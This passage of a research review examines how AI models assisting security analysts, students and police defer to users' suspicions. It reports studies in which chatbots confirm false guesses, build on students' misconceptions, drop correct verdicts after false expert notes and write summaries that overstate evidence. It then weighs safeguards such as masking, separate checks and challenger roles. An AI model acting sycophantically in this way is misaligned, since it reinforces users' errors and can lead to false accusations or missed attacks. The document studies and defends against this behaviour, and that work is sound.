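| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. The default group became slightly more confident, although hardly anyone in it was right. Its results closely resembled those of the group whose chatbot was instructed to confirm every guess.

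All the triples obeyed the true rule, so nobody received false information. The harm came from how the triples were selected. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20. Then 1,000 triples fit the true rule, even numbers, but only eight fit the narrow rule, even numbers increasing by two. If someone picks a triple at random from those that fit the rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times as probable under the narrow rule as under the true one. A participant who believes the chatbot picks triples this way has good reason to become more confident in the wrong answer. A single random triple such as 14-4-10 would rule out the narrow rule.

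This is the mechanism behind Batista and Griffiths' proof, described earlier. They also show that when the examples come from the world regardless of the guess, a perfect reasoner ends up favouring whichever hypothesis best predicts the examples, which is the true one if it is among those considered.

An agent told of a suspected theft might return the login, the archive and the transfer from the file server. All three are genuine, but they also fit a backup. The log from an ordinary night would be the equivalent of a random triple, and it might show the same transfer at the same time.

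Most people who saw random examples still didn't find the rule, but the group's average confidence fell by 57 points. It must therefore have been at least 57 after the first triple. For many, the benefit was probably learning that their guess was wrong.

Examples chosen to contradict the guess led to fewer discoveries than random ones, perhaps because a triple such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers". If so, asking a model to argue that no theft occurred may be less useful than looking at a broad sample of the logs.

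A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. That is more than in the default group, though the difference could be due to chance. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to explain the default chatbot's poor result.

More people dropped out of the random group than any other, with about 16% giving no final confidence rating. Even if they had all failed, roughly 25% of the group would have found the rule, still four times the default rate. A bigger limitation is that the task was abstract, took about five minutes and had no stakes. Participants also couldn't look for examples themselves, whereas an analyst can open the logs.

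### Students with a mistaken idea

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to an investigation. It asked 24 undergraduates to find out why two small machine-learning programs performed badly. Each program contained four planted errors, such as data in the wrong format. The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help.

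Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, both running on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model with access to the solutions listed the student's misconceptions for the chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support the student's ideas anyway, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the mistakes.

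Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely, and some students made the program worse.

The students asked mistaken questions about equally often in both conditions and relied on the chatbots' advice to a similar extent. But they spent much more time following bad advice from the sycophantic chatbot, because its advice built on their mistakes. One student, who said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot", asked a question based on a false idea and received code unrelated to the real problem. The student took the reply as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying to get the code to run.

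Bo and colleagues also measured the students' beliefs before and after they used the chatbot, using 12 statements about possible faults. The less sycophantic chatbot reduced their confidence in false beliefs, while the sycophantic one made no significant difference. Neither significantly changed their confidence in correct beliefs. The sycophantic chatbot therefore did harm mostly by failing to correct the wrong ideas students began with.

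Only seven of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy. Twelve noticed no difference, and five mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting. The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, but gave the less sycophantic one higher marks for suggesting alternatives. Several blamed themselves for the difference. One thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because their own questions had not been open-ended enough.

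That student may have been partly right. In pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved much alike when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", so the researchers had the students form hypotheses first. An analyst who starts with the hypothesis "an attacker phished our administrator" is working under the conditions in which the chatbots differed most.

Users may reject a chatbot's correction even when it is right. One student denied that a program had a particular fault, and the less sycophantic chatbot correctly replied that the fault was there. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. An analyst who is sure of a theft might react the same way to a chatbot's reply that the evidence probably shows a backup.

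The experiment probably overstates the difference an analyst would see between two commercial models. One chatbot had explicit instructions to agree, and the other received a list of the user's mistakes, which no ordinary chatbot has. The participants were also novices. On the other hand, they could run their program at any time and see its score, and most still didn't notice what was happening. Forensic analysts have no such score to check their account of an incident against.

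### Real incidents at Google

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 security analysts at Google, where Kramer is a researcher. Twelve of the analysts had more than ten years' experience. The study used 50 real, closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, covering cloud intrusions, exposed passwords and keys, malware, phishing and the hijacking of machines to mine cryptocurrency. The model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a short summary of each incident from its ticket.

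Fifteen of the analysts compared these summaries with the ones colleagues had written at the time, without being told which was which. In 211 comparisons, they preferred the human summary 61% of the time. They pointed out missing details in the model's summary in 35% of the comparisons and factual errors in 42%. The model is now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the kinds of error are still relevant.

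Some of the errors were steps in the story that the ticket didn't support. One summary included a guess about how a secret key had leaked. Another included a claim that a project's owner was improving security, which wasn't in the ticket. A third overstated the importance of a compromised machine. The model's instructions were to stick to facts and make no assumptions.

The tickets also contained the investigators' suspicions. Analysts at Google write down hypotheses as they work, so a ticket can include ideas they later abandoned. They also tag suspected root causes. In an example ticket that Kramer and colleagues print, these tags reach the model under the heading "Incident Causes", with nothing to mark them as suspicions. A model could likewise take the night shift's "stolen password" for an established cause.

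Kramer and colleagues didn't vary the tags or compare the errors with the hypotheses in the tickets, so it is unknown whether this happened. The risk may also have been lower than usual because the incidents were closed, and many of the suspected causes had probably been confirmed by then. A summary written halfway through an investigation would depend more on guesses.

In the next part of the study, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts. They reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 59% of them, and the typical edit changed 27% of the text. One draft did not mention how an attacker had got in. An analyst rewrote it to say that the attacker had "most likely" got in through a weak password, which marks this step as an inference.

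Two other analysts then compared the edited summaries with the original human ones and preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons. This is good evidence that an expert can produce a useful report by correcting a model's draft, but weaker evidence that the report is accurate, since the analysts chose the better summary and didn't count the remaining errors. The edited summaries were also about 30% longer, and the original writers may have been under more time pressure.

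One participant favored writing summaries without help because it forced the analyst to step back and check that they had followed every lead and that "everything adds up". If a model writes a fluent account, the analyst may never notice that no evidence supports the phishing step.

### What analysts type

How much analysts influence a model depends partly on how often they tell it what they suspect. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed the 3,090 GPT-4 queries mentioned at the start, which analysts at the security company eSentire sent between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts most often asked some version of "what does [x] do", where x was usually a computer command. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of queries.

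These questions look much more neutral than "how did the theft happen?", but Singh and colleagues didn't record whether a query contained a hypothesis. To group similar questions, they replaced the specific details with a placeholder, which could hide a suspicion in the material the analyst pasted. Their closest category to this covers questions that seek to confirm a known or suspected fact, but it also includes open-ended ones. It contains only 138 queries, about 4% of the total.

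Few of the queries resembled the file-server case. Singh and colleagues classed 34 as analysis of alerts or logs, and 39 as questions about what had happened in an event or what its outcome was. The company's restrictions help explain this, since analysts could not submit confidential data and the model had no access to internal systems, so they could hardly have asked it to reconstruct a customer's incident. Analysts would probably ask different questions of an agent that could read tickets and search logs.

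A model can also add interpretation when the question is neutral. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred the intent behind it and pointed out suspicious behaviour. One reply described a command as an attempt to log in as a particular user without a password. That might be correct, but the analyst had asked only about the command's function, and the reply also suggested an attack.

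CSIRO, the Australian science agency involved in the study, interprets the results as showing that analysts preferred evidence and context to support their own decisions. The low number of requests for a verdict is consistent with that, but it could also mean that analysts saw little point in asking for one when they could not share the relevant data. CSIRO plans a follow-up using two years of queries and the analysts' accounts of their experience, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

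Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, also examined how analysts at a major security provider voluntarily used a model over ten months. They used topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by subject. It can show what analysts ask about, but it isn't designed to detect what they already believe.

### Trust in a working security centre

By 2026 some analysts were giving models much more of the investigation to do. Banstola and colleagues spent 14 months in the university security centre where they built their agent, and other analysts there used it for the last four months. In more than 90% of the cases the team studied, analysts reused the agent's output in the report that closed the ticket. The heaviest users saved about 30–50% of their time per ticket, although that figure relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took.

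Reusing a report doesn't show that its conclusion was right. Most alerts are harmless, so an agent that tended to label them harmless could produce many acceptable reports and still miss attacks. The researchers observed normal work and ran no controlled experiment, which they considered impractical in that setting.

They attribute the high rate of reuse largely to how easily analysts could check the output. The agent presents evidence in the same form as a manual report, and a later version added screenshots of the web pages it had looked up. This makes a misquoted record easy to spot, but it helps less when the agent never ran the decisive search. If the agent didn't open the backup log, for example, the analyst has no screenshot of it to check.

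Analysts also became more comfortable trusting the agent the more they adapted it to their own routines. That trust may be justified if they know their network well. But an agent that follows an analyst's usual line of inquiry is also likely to miss what the analyst would miss, and a report that looks like the analyst's own work may receive less scrutiny. Banstola and colleagues didn't test this. It's also possible that analysts put more effort into adapting the agent because they already trusted it.

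Practitioners worry about trusting models too much. Thurner and colleagues asked their 25 interviewees to rate five risks, and over-reliance ranked highest in almost every interview. A few admitted they didn't always check a model's output. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, "and then they skip it again and again". Others blamed time pressure, fatigue and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong for over-reliance.

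The interviewees had much less to say about bias, and one dismissed the idea that a technical system could be biased unless somebody built the bias in. The researchers had described bias as a problem in the training data or outputs that leads to unfair decisions. They didn't ask about sycophancy, so the interviews can't show whether practitioners would recognise their own suspicion as a source of error.

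About half of the interviewees blamed models' mistakes on a lack of context, and most saw more context as a remedy. The backup schedule would help on the file server, but added context could also include old tickets and earlier verdicts. One interviewee suggested comparing each alert with past ones and recommending whatever analysts had done before. If analysts had wrongly dismissed a similar alert, that mistake would become part of the context.

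*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what security practitioners write about models on Reddit. According to Banstola and colleagues, research based on such discussions and on interviews has found substantial use, along with concerns about reliability, checking and leaks of sensitive data. These are opinions, and they don't establish how often the feared errors occur.

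### Police case files

Police and prosecutors are starting to use similar tools, and mistakes in this work can deprive people of their freedom. *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) describes several. Axon's Draft One writes police reports from body-camera footage. Truleo's system reads investigative case files and produces summaries, timelines and leads. Thomson Reuters offers prosecutors a version of its CoCounsel tool that summarises evidence and can draft charging documents.

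Laperruque, a policy advocate at the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that such tools could come to favour what their users want to hear if developers train them on users' ratings. An investigator might rely more on a tool that supports their suspicion. A prosecutor's tool might identify too little of the evidence that helps the defendant, which American prosecutors must disclose.

Laperruque raises these as concerns, but he measured nothing and reports no case in which sycophancy distorted a police file. He also doesn't show that these companies train their products on officers' ratings. The experiments on other tasks make his concerns reasonable, but the problem in policing could be anywhere from negligible to serious.

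How officers use the tools will also matter. Truleo encourages them to ask "what am I missing?", which is better than asking "how did the suspect do it?" because the answer can include gaps and alternative explanations. An outside tester could plant evidence against the officer's theory in a case file and check whether the system reports it when asked what is missing.

Laperruque mainly demands independent tests of this kind, and he suggests that pausing the purchase and use of these tools may be best. He says that nobody outside Axon reviews or tests Draft One, and that Axon designed it not to record which parts of a report the officer edited. Without that record, nobody can count how often officers correct the software. Google's researchers had both versions of each draft, so they could measure how much the analysts changed.

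One possible defence of these tools is that people also make mistakes, and the Google study partly supports it. Analysts found factual errors in only 4% of the human summaries, but in 41% of comparisons they said the model's summary included relevant details or was more complete. The digital forensic examiners in Sunde and Dror's experiment also reported different traces from the same file. A fair test would therefore compare investigators using the tool with similar investigators working alone, rather than compare the tool with an error-free standard.

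Another defence is that a person still makes the final decision. Most of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted analysts to verify a model's output before anyone acts on it, and one described a rule that two people must approve a response plan. But the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment also decided for themselves which advice to follow, and most didn't notice that one chatbot was reinforcing their mistakes. Human approval is a stronger safeguard when the person returns to the original evidence, because an officer who reads only a summary can't see what it left out. Google's analysts, for example, read the full ticket before judging its summary.

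## Which safeguards work on models

People who approve a model's report can correct only what they notice, so it would be better to prevent a suspicion from distorting the report. Most of the procedures in forensic laboratories have a rough equivalent for models, and researchers have tried several. None of these trials involved an analyst's suspected attack chain. The closest trials used false notes about code, false expert reviews of another agent's work, or security alerts with no analyst's suspicion attached.

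A useful trial of a safeguard has to count both false accusations and missed attacks. Shahriar and colleagues found that suggestions mostly moved models' thresholds for reporting an attack, and the effect persisted when they removed most of the random variation from the models' answers. A safeguard that only moves the threshold back will prevent some false accusations but also make models miss some real attacks.

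### Warning the model

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model to ignore other people's conclusions. This is like asking human examiners to resist bias by willpower, which works poorly.

Brown and colleagues tried such a warning on Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with three other remedies. As in their main experiment, Sonnet graded another agent's work after reading a note from a supposed expert who disagreed with its original verdict. In a one-line warning, they told Sonnet that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.

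| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned by a false note | Wrong verdicts corrected by a true note |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Longer instructions based on the model's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each part of the task | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that rejects unsupported verdicts of failure | 16% | 29% |

The warning prevented most of the harm but also removed most of the benefit. Under the signal detection model from earlier sections, it made Sonnet more reluctant to accept any note but left its ability to tell true notes from false ones about the same.

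On these figures, the warning raises accuracy if fewer than about 42% of the notes that contradict the model are true, and lowers it if more are. An experienced analyst's suspicions could well be right more often than that.

Requiring the model to cite evidence did little, perhaps because Sonnet usually had the right evidence already and deferred to the note anyway. The warning would probably help less in practice than it did in the test, since Brown and colleagues wrote it knowing what kind of note the model would receive. A warning about earlier reviews might not protect against bias from a ticket title or a leading question.

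Liu and Gao got more discouraging results with instructions. In their experiment on flawed code, they reworded the analyser's false assurances as claims the model still had to verify, and the share of flawed functions that deepseek-chat recognised rose from 64% to 82%. But they had chosen this wording as the best of four on those same functions. When they tested it on new functions, the share rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

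Two other safeguards they tested did no better. Asking the model to quote the code before relying on a note produced a gain that wasn't significant. Printing the contradicting line of code right next to a false note had no effect. An analyst who finds a prompt that seems to fix the problem in a few cases should therefore test it on others before trusting it.

### Checking each claim separately

Liu and Gao then moved the checking into a separate step. In one call, the model compares each claim in the notes with the code. In a second call, it looks for flaws in the function, using the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicts.

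They developed this method on one set of functions, settled their hypotheses, and then ran it once on 300 new pairs. With false assurances, deepseek-chat recognised 66% of the flawed functions, up from 54%. It caught 23 that it had missed before and missed six that it had caught. Its accuracy with true notes didn't change. Qwen-plus improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance, and may have become slightly worse with true notes.

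On the development set, showing the model which claims were false produced a gain of 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for deleting them. So if the night shift on the file server wrote that the transfer was a backup, but the backup log contradicts this, telling the model about the contradiction may work better than removing the note.

The method needs records that can settle the claim. A model can check "the 02:47 transfer was the nightly backup" against the backup log, but nothing on the file server shows whether an attacker got the password by phishing. The check can be wrong too. Deepseek-chat also rejected many of the analyser's true concerns, so a similar check might reject a correct suspicion and help to clear a thief.

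### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Another of Liu and Gao's methods is the closest test of linear sequential unmasking. The model first judged the function without any notes, then received the notes and reconsidered.

This did little against false assurances, with a gain of about 5 points, but it was the only method that made true notes measurably useful. It raised accuracy by 5 points when the model received all the true notes. Liu and Gao tried it only on the development set, so the result needs the same caution as the result for the wording that later failed. Combining it with the separate check gained 6 points with false assurances, less than the check gained alone.

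The trial also left out much of the human procedure. Liu and Gao released all the notes at once and let the model revise its verdict freely. Nobody seems to have tested the stricter human procedure on a model.

It is also unclear whether disclosing the suspicion late is safer, because SycEval and a study by Yao and colleagues got opposite results on whether models give in more easily before or after they have answered. Even if the model gives in, the saved first answer lets the analyst see what the suspicion changed. If the model changes its verdict from "probably a backup" to "theft" without citing any new record, the new verdict deserves little trust.

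### Keeping the suspicion from the model

A case manager protects a human examiner from bias by passing on only relevant facts. This is easier with a model in one respect, because a new session starts without the contents of the previous one, whereas an examiner can't forget a confession. The investigator's suspicion can still reach the model through the system prompt, the ticket or any notes the software has stored.

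The clearest support for masking comes from security code review. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), removing the text that accompanied a code change restored all the relevant detections that misleading descriptions had suppressed. Masking isn't standard practice. Shahriar and colleagues showed that three existing code review tools put the contributor's own description into the same prompt as the code, without separating the two.

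Removing information doesn't always help, though. Liu and Gao also tried deleting all the analyser's assurances. Deleting false assurances did not help, and when the assurances were true, the model recognised 10 percentage points fewer of the flawed functions without them.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 planted errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, with and without the original request for the work. The models did about as well either way. Their scores changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, and Song didn't test whether these differences were significant. But the request was a neutral description of the task, so it may have contained little that could bias a reviewer.

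An agent that has to find its own evidence is harder to protect from bias. If it doesn't know that anyone suspects a theft, it may not look at the outbound traffic. In Brown and colleagues' film example, the note prompted the search that the model had skipped.

The compromise suggested for human examiners, in which one person searches and another interprets, would be simple to copy with models. One session could search the logs knowing the suspicion, and a new session could interpret the results without knowing it. This has not been tested on models. The suspicion would also still determine what the first session looked for, unless that session had to collect evidence for the innocent explanation as well.

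### Asking for a second opinion

Blind verification seems even easier to copy. The analyst opens a new session, supplies the same records without the first answer, and compares the two verdicts. However, two sessions with the same model tend to make the same mistakes.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on rough estimates of unknown quantities. On three of its four data sets, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. For answers from different models, the correlation was about 0.6. (On the fourth data set, the figures were about 0.7 and 0.4.)

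In the file-server illustration, a verdict of "theft" raised the probability of theft from 10% to 32%, and a second, fully independent verdict raised it to 67%. If the correlations for numerical estimates also applied to verdicts on logs, the signal detection model would give these results:

- A second "theft" from the same model would raise the probability to about 38%.
- A second "theft" from a different, equally accurate model would raise it to about 46%.

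The correlations between models' errors on forensic questions are unknown, but asking the same model twice probably helps little. Even a different model isn't fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. Models from the same developer agreed more often in their mistakes. So did more accurate models, which is unfortunate because an analyst would naturally want a second opinion from another very good model.

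In Song's experiment, two reviews by Claude in separate new sessions found 43% of the errors planted in work by Claude Opus 4.6, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, and that difference could be chance, so part of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model.

A new session alone made little difference. Claude's score for finding errors without raising false alarms was 29% in a new session and 27% in the session that had produced the work, which wasn't a significant difference. But in an earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song found that a second review went better in a new session than in the old one.

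These results are tentative. Claude's three rounds of reviews in new sessions found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used only the best round. Song had no original output to check the records of Claude's reviews against. The reviewers also had no suggestion to resist, so the experiment measured missed errors rather than bias.

### A separate challenger and judge

Asking a model to review its own verdict in the same session can introduce more errors than it fixes. In the alert triage test by Tsegai and colleagues, self-review changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Most of the changes turned dismissals into escalations, and in 74 of the 95 cases the model had found no new record and had only reinterpreted the same evidence. When the model instead answered checking questions about its verdict, it corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong,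 mostly by dismissing real attacks.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA, which separates the roles:

1. An investigator decides what to search for, and an ordinary program runs the searches and records the results.
2. The investigator commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
3. A challenger receives the verdict and the records, but not the investigator's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and missing evidence.
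4. A judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the records, then decides or asks for another round of searches.

The judge needs concrete evidence of an attack to pass an alert to an analyst. It needs evidence of a harmless cause or a sufficiently complete search to dismiss one.

One alert concerned seven successful logins to an email account within three minutes. The investigator called it an attack with 0.95 confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person. The challenger pointed out that they all came from the same internal address, with no failed attempts, and that an email program reconnecting would leave the same pattern. The judge correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

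AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for the best of the simpler methods. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the others. This workload is reasonable because 18.0% of the alerts belonged to the attack. Of the 230 alerts it sent, 12 were harmless.

The challenger and the judge contributed less to this than the design suggests. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time correctly clearing a harmless alert. It never reversed the investigator's dismissal of a real attack. The investigator had therefore already caught every attack that AIDA caught, probably because it searched better and treated an empty search as a gap in the evidence instead of a sign that the alert was harmless.

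A test on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack, shows the same thing. The table converts the published rates into alert counts.

| Who made the decision | Attack alerts caught | Harmless alerts passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 50 of 54 | 5 of 246 |
| Challenger, after the investigator | 51 of 54 | 9 of 246 |
| Judge, without a challenger | 52 of 54 | 4 of 246 |
| Judge, with a challenger (the full system) | 50 of 54 | 1 of 246 |

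Only the version that let the challenger make the final decision differed from the full system by more than chance is likely to explain. Whoever has the job of finding fault should apparently not also make the final decision. The effect of including a challenger at all could be due to chance, and the full system used more than twice as much text as the version without one.

Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same recording, which may have inflated the results. On a recording of a different attack, the system still caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and passed on only two harmless ones. It missed the other attack alert because the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert, and the challenger and the judge accepted this incomplete evidence.

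AIDA isn't blind verification, because the challenger and the judge both know the investigator's verdict. No one tested it with an analyst's suspicion, either. If the night-shift note were in the shared record, all three roles would read it, and since they run on the same model, they might all give it too much weight. The system costs about 11 cents per alert with GPT-4.1, compared with 1.6 cents for a single pass. For a security centre with 10,000 alerts a day, that is about $1,090 a day instead of $160.

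### Making the model consider rival explanations

Forensic laboratories can also ask examiners to write down rival explanations. Researchers can test models with Wason's game, a psychology task in which players guess a hidden rule about three numbers. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) let models propose triples and told them whether each one fitted the rule. The models mostly proposed triples that agreed with their current guess, as many people do.

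Jhaveri and colleagues tried two instructions that help people. The first was to take a property of the model's last triple and test the opposite. The second was to look for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, the average success rate rose from 42% to 55% with the first instruction and 57% with the second. The five models without such reasoning improved from 19% to 25% with the first but fell to 13% with the second.

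With reasoning switched on, the three Qwen models found the rule more often but proposed a smaller share of triples that contradicted their guess. Reasoning alone therefore did not make them test their guesses more critically, so the instruction seems to add something that reasoning does not.

The analyst could apply the same idea to the file server by asking for nights without the remote login seen on the suspicious night. If 38 gigabytes leave the server on those nights too, the login probably had nothing to do with the transfer. The comparison is loose, though, because a model in the game could make up any triple and learn at once whether it fitted the rule, while the logs cover only nights that happened. The models in the game were also testing their own guesses, not a user's.

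Marozzo and Liò built rival explanations into their system for diagnosing technical faults. The system records "the pump hums but does not start" as an observation and "I think the non-return valve is faulty" as a guess. It may add the guess to its list of possible causes, but it doesn't count the guess as evidence for any of them.

The system then makes two diagnoses. One part interviews the user and names a cause without access to the list. Another part weights each cause on the list and adjusts the weights after informative answers. Before each adjustment, a third part names an observation that would weaken the leading cause. If the two diagnoses disagree, the system asks a question whose answer should distinguish between them. It keeps the interviewer's diagnosis unless a specific observation favours the other one and passes a separate check.

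On 100 cases, the full system scored 79.2 out of 100, compared with 72.8 for a model that reasoned and asked questions without this structure. The advantage was similar with two other models, at 6 to 8 points. Removing the list of rival causes lowered the score to 72.8, and removing the search for contrary observations lowered it to 74.0. Removing any one of the other four parts lowered it by 1 to 4 points. Marozzo and Liò give no margins of error for these component tests, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

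Exploring more hypotheses didn't necessarily help. A method that explored 21 possible causes per case scored only 61.5, although the causes were often good. The full system explored nine on average.

Separating guesses from observations is the part of the system most relevant to an analyst's suspicion. Marozzo and Liò didn't remove it in any of their component tests, so nobody knows how much it helps the system resist a misleading guess.

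### Training the model to leave a case open

Training is meant to change a model's habits rather than work around them, as instructions and extra sessions do. Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that closed most of their undetermined accident cases, in two stages. First it imitated 545 example investigations written by GPT-6 Sol. Then it practised on cases and received a reward whenever its decision to close a case or leave it open was correct.

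| | Before training | After the examples | After the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed cases with a known cause | 81% | 45% | 81% |
| Left undetermined cases open | 19% | 93% | 85% |
| Overstated the evidence | 97% | 35% | 38% |
| Addressed rival explanations | 19% | 38% | 17% |
| Fall in closures when the key evidence was missing | 6 points | 26 points | 16 points |

The examples made the model much more careful, but it then failed to close more than half of the cases it should have closed. The rewards for correct verdicts largely fixed this, but they also made its decisions depend less on the key evidence, and its attention to rival explanations returned to roughly the original level. A model rewarded only for correct verdicts apparently learns to use whatever helps it reach them, including clues such as which agency investigated the case. Such clues don't fully explain the improvement,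 because the model also got better at distinguishing between cases from the same kind of source.

Bi and colleagues found that the training examples had to include unsolved cases. Without them, the trained model never left a case open. Rewarding well-argued answers as well as correct decisions made the model leave too many cases open, and one version closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed. Prompting the untrained model to keep a written list of hypotheses was not an adequate substitute for training, since the model still left only 18% of the undetermined cases open.

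Jhaveri and colleagues found some evidence that such habits carry over to new tasks. After they trained a small Qwen model to test opposites in the number game, it did better in a different game about working out which objects switch on a machine. It also solved more mathematics problems after being told that its first answer was wrong, but a larger Qwen model showed no significant gain in mathematics.

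Neither team tested whether a user's suspicion swayed the trained models. Blank and colleagues came closer to testing this. When they swapped the labels on the training data, a model almost stopped abandoning correct answers. But a model that never changes its answer when challenged would also keep a wrong answer when the analyst is right. Most analysts can't retrain a commercial model, so they depend on its developer for this safeguard.

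### A full procedure for the file server

For the three artefacts on the file server, the analyst could combine the safeguards like this:

1. **Write down the explanations.** The analyst notes "theft" and "off-site backup", what each should have left behind, and the guess about phishing. The model doesn't see this note yet.
2. **Collect evidence for both.** Besides the login, archive and network records, this includes the backup log, the maintenance calendar and the same records for nine ordinary nights.
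3. **Ask a neutral question in a new session.** The model receives the records without the ticket title or the night-shift note. It reports what each record shows, which explanations fit and what is missing. The analyst saves the answer.
4. **Check the claims in the notes.** A separate session compares each claim, such as "stolen password", with the records and marks it as supported, contradicted or impossible to check.
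5. **Disclose the rest in order.** The first session receives the results of these checks, then last week's phishing messages and finally, if at all, the suspicion. Every change to its answer must cite a record.
6. **Ask a different developer's model.** It receives the records from step 2 without the first answer. If the two models disagree, the analyst goes back to the logs.
7. **Try the ordinary nights.** With the dates removed, the model judges each night in its own session.

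Suppose the first answer is that the records fit both explanations. With the earlier odds, and counting the archive and the transfer as one artefact, the probability of theft is 31%. If the backup log shows a 38-gigabyte job going to the same outside address, the evidence for theft mostly disappears. If the log is intact and shows no such job, the probability rises to 82%, assuming that this finding is ten times as probable in a theft as in a backup. If the log is missing, an intruder may have deleted it or the record-keeping may just be poor, so the case should stay open.

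Even at 82%, the phishing step is still a guess. The report should state that an outsider may have used the administrator's password and that nobody knows how they got it.

The model's verdicts on the ordinary nights show how much weight to give its verdict on the suspicious one. If it finds "theft" on three of the nine ordinary nights, its false alarm rate on this network is roughly one in three. A verdict of "theft" for the suspicious night then has a likelihood ratio of at most about 3, which would raise a 10% probability of theft to no more than 25%. Nine nights give only a rough estimate, but that is better than accepting the verdict without one.

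Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, and its steps may not add up to a larger benefit. Liu and Gao combined two of their own steps and found that the benefits did not add up. An analyst with little time could start with the backup log and a neutral question in a new session. Both are quick, and the log is the only step here that might settle the question.

The table compares the evidence for each safeguard in people and in models.

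| Safeguard | Evidence in people | Evidence in models | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against bias | Willpower is a poor defence | Brown and colleagues: far fewer harmful changes, but also fewer helpful ones | Partly; it mostly makes the model more reluctant to change its verdict |
| Withholding irrelevant information | Indirect, from experiments on contextual bias | *When AI Agrees Too Much*: restored missed detections in code review | Probably, for evidence the model is given; untested for searches of logs |
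| Recording a judgement before disclosure | Mostly reasoning and the Mayfield case | Liu and Gao: little protection from false notes, in a preliminary trial | Unclear; disclosure in several steps is untested |
| Blind verification | Little direct evidence that it beats informed verification | Song: a mixed pair of models found more errors than two reviews by the same model | Weakly with the same model, somewhat better with another; untested against a suspicion |
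| Separate check of each claim | No direct trial | Liu and Gao: a clear gain for one model, an uncertain one for another | Promising if the records can settle the claim |
| Separate challenger and judge | Informed verifiers caught every false identification in one experiment | Tsegai and colleagues: fewer false alarms, but no additional attacks found | Promising; untested against a suspicion |
| Written rival explanations | Research shows the need, not the benefit | Jhaveri and colleagues and Marozzo and Liò: better results on other tasks | Promising, especially for models that reason; barely tested against a user's guess |
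| Evidence line-up | Mostly indirect | None | Untested |
| Tests disguised as casework | They measure errors but don't prevent them | None in forensic use | Untested |
| Training | Little evidence that experience protects examiners | Bi and colleagues: less overstatement, with some costs | Partly; untested against a suspicion |
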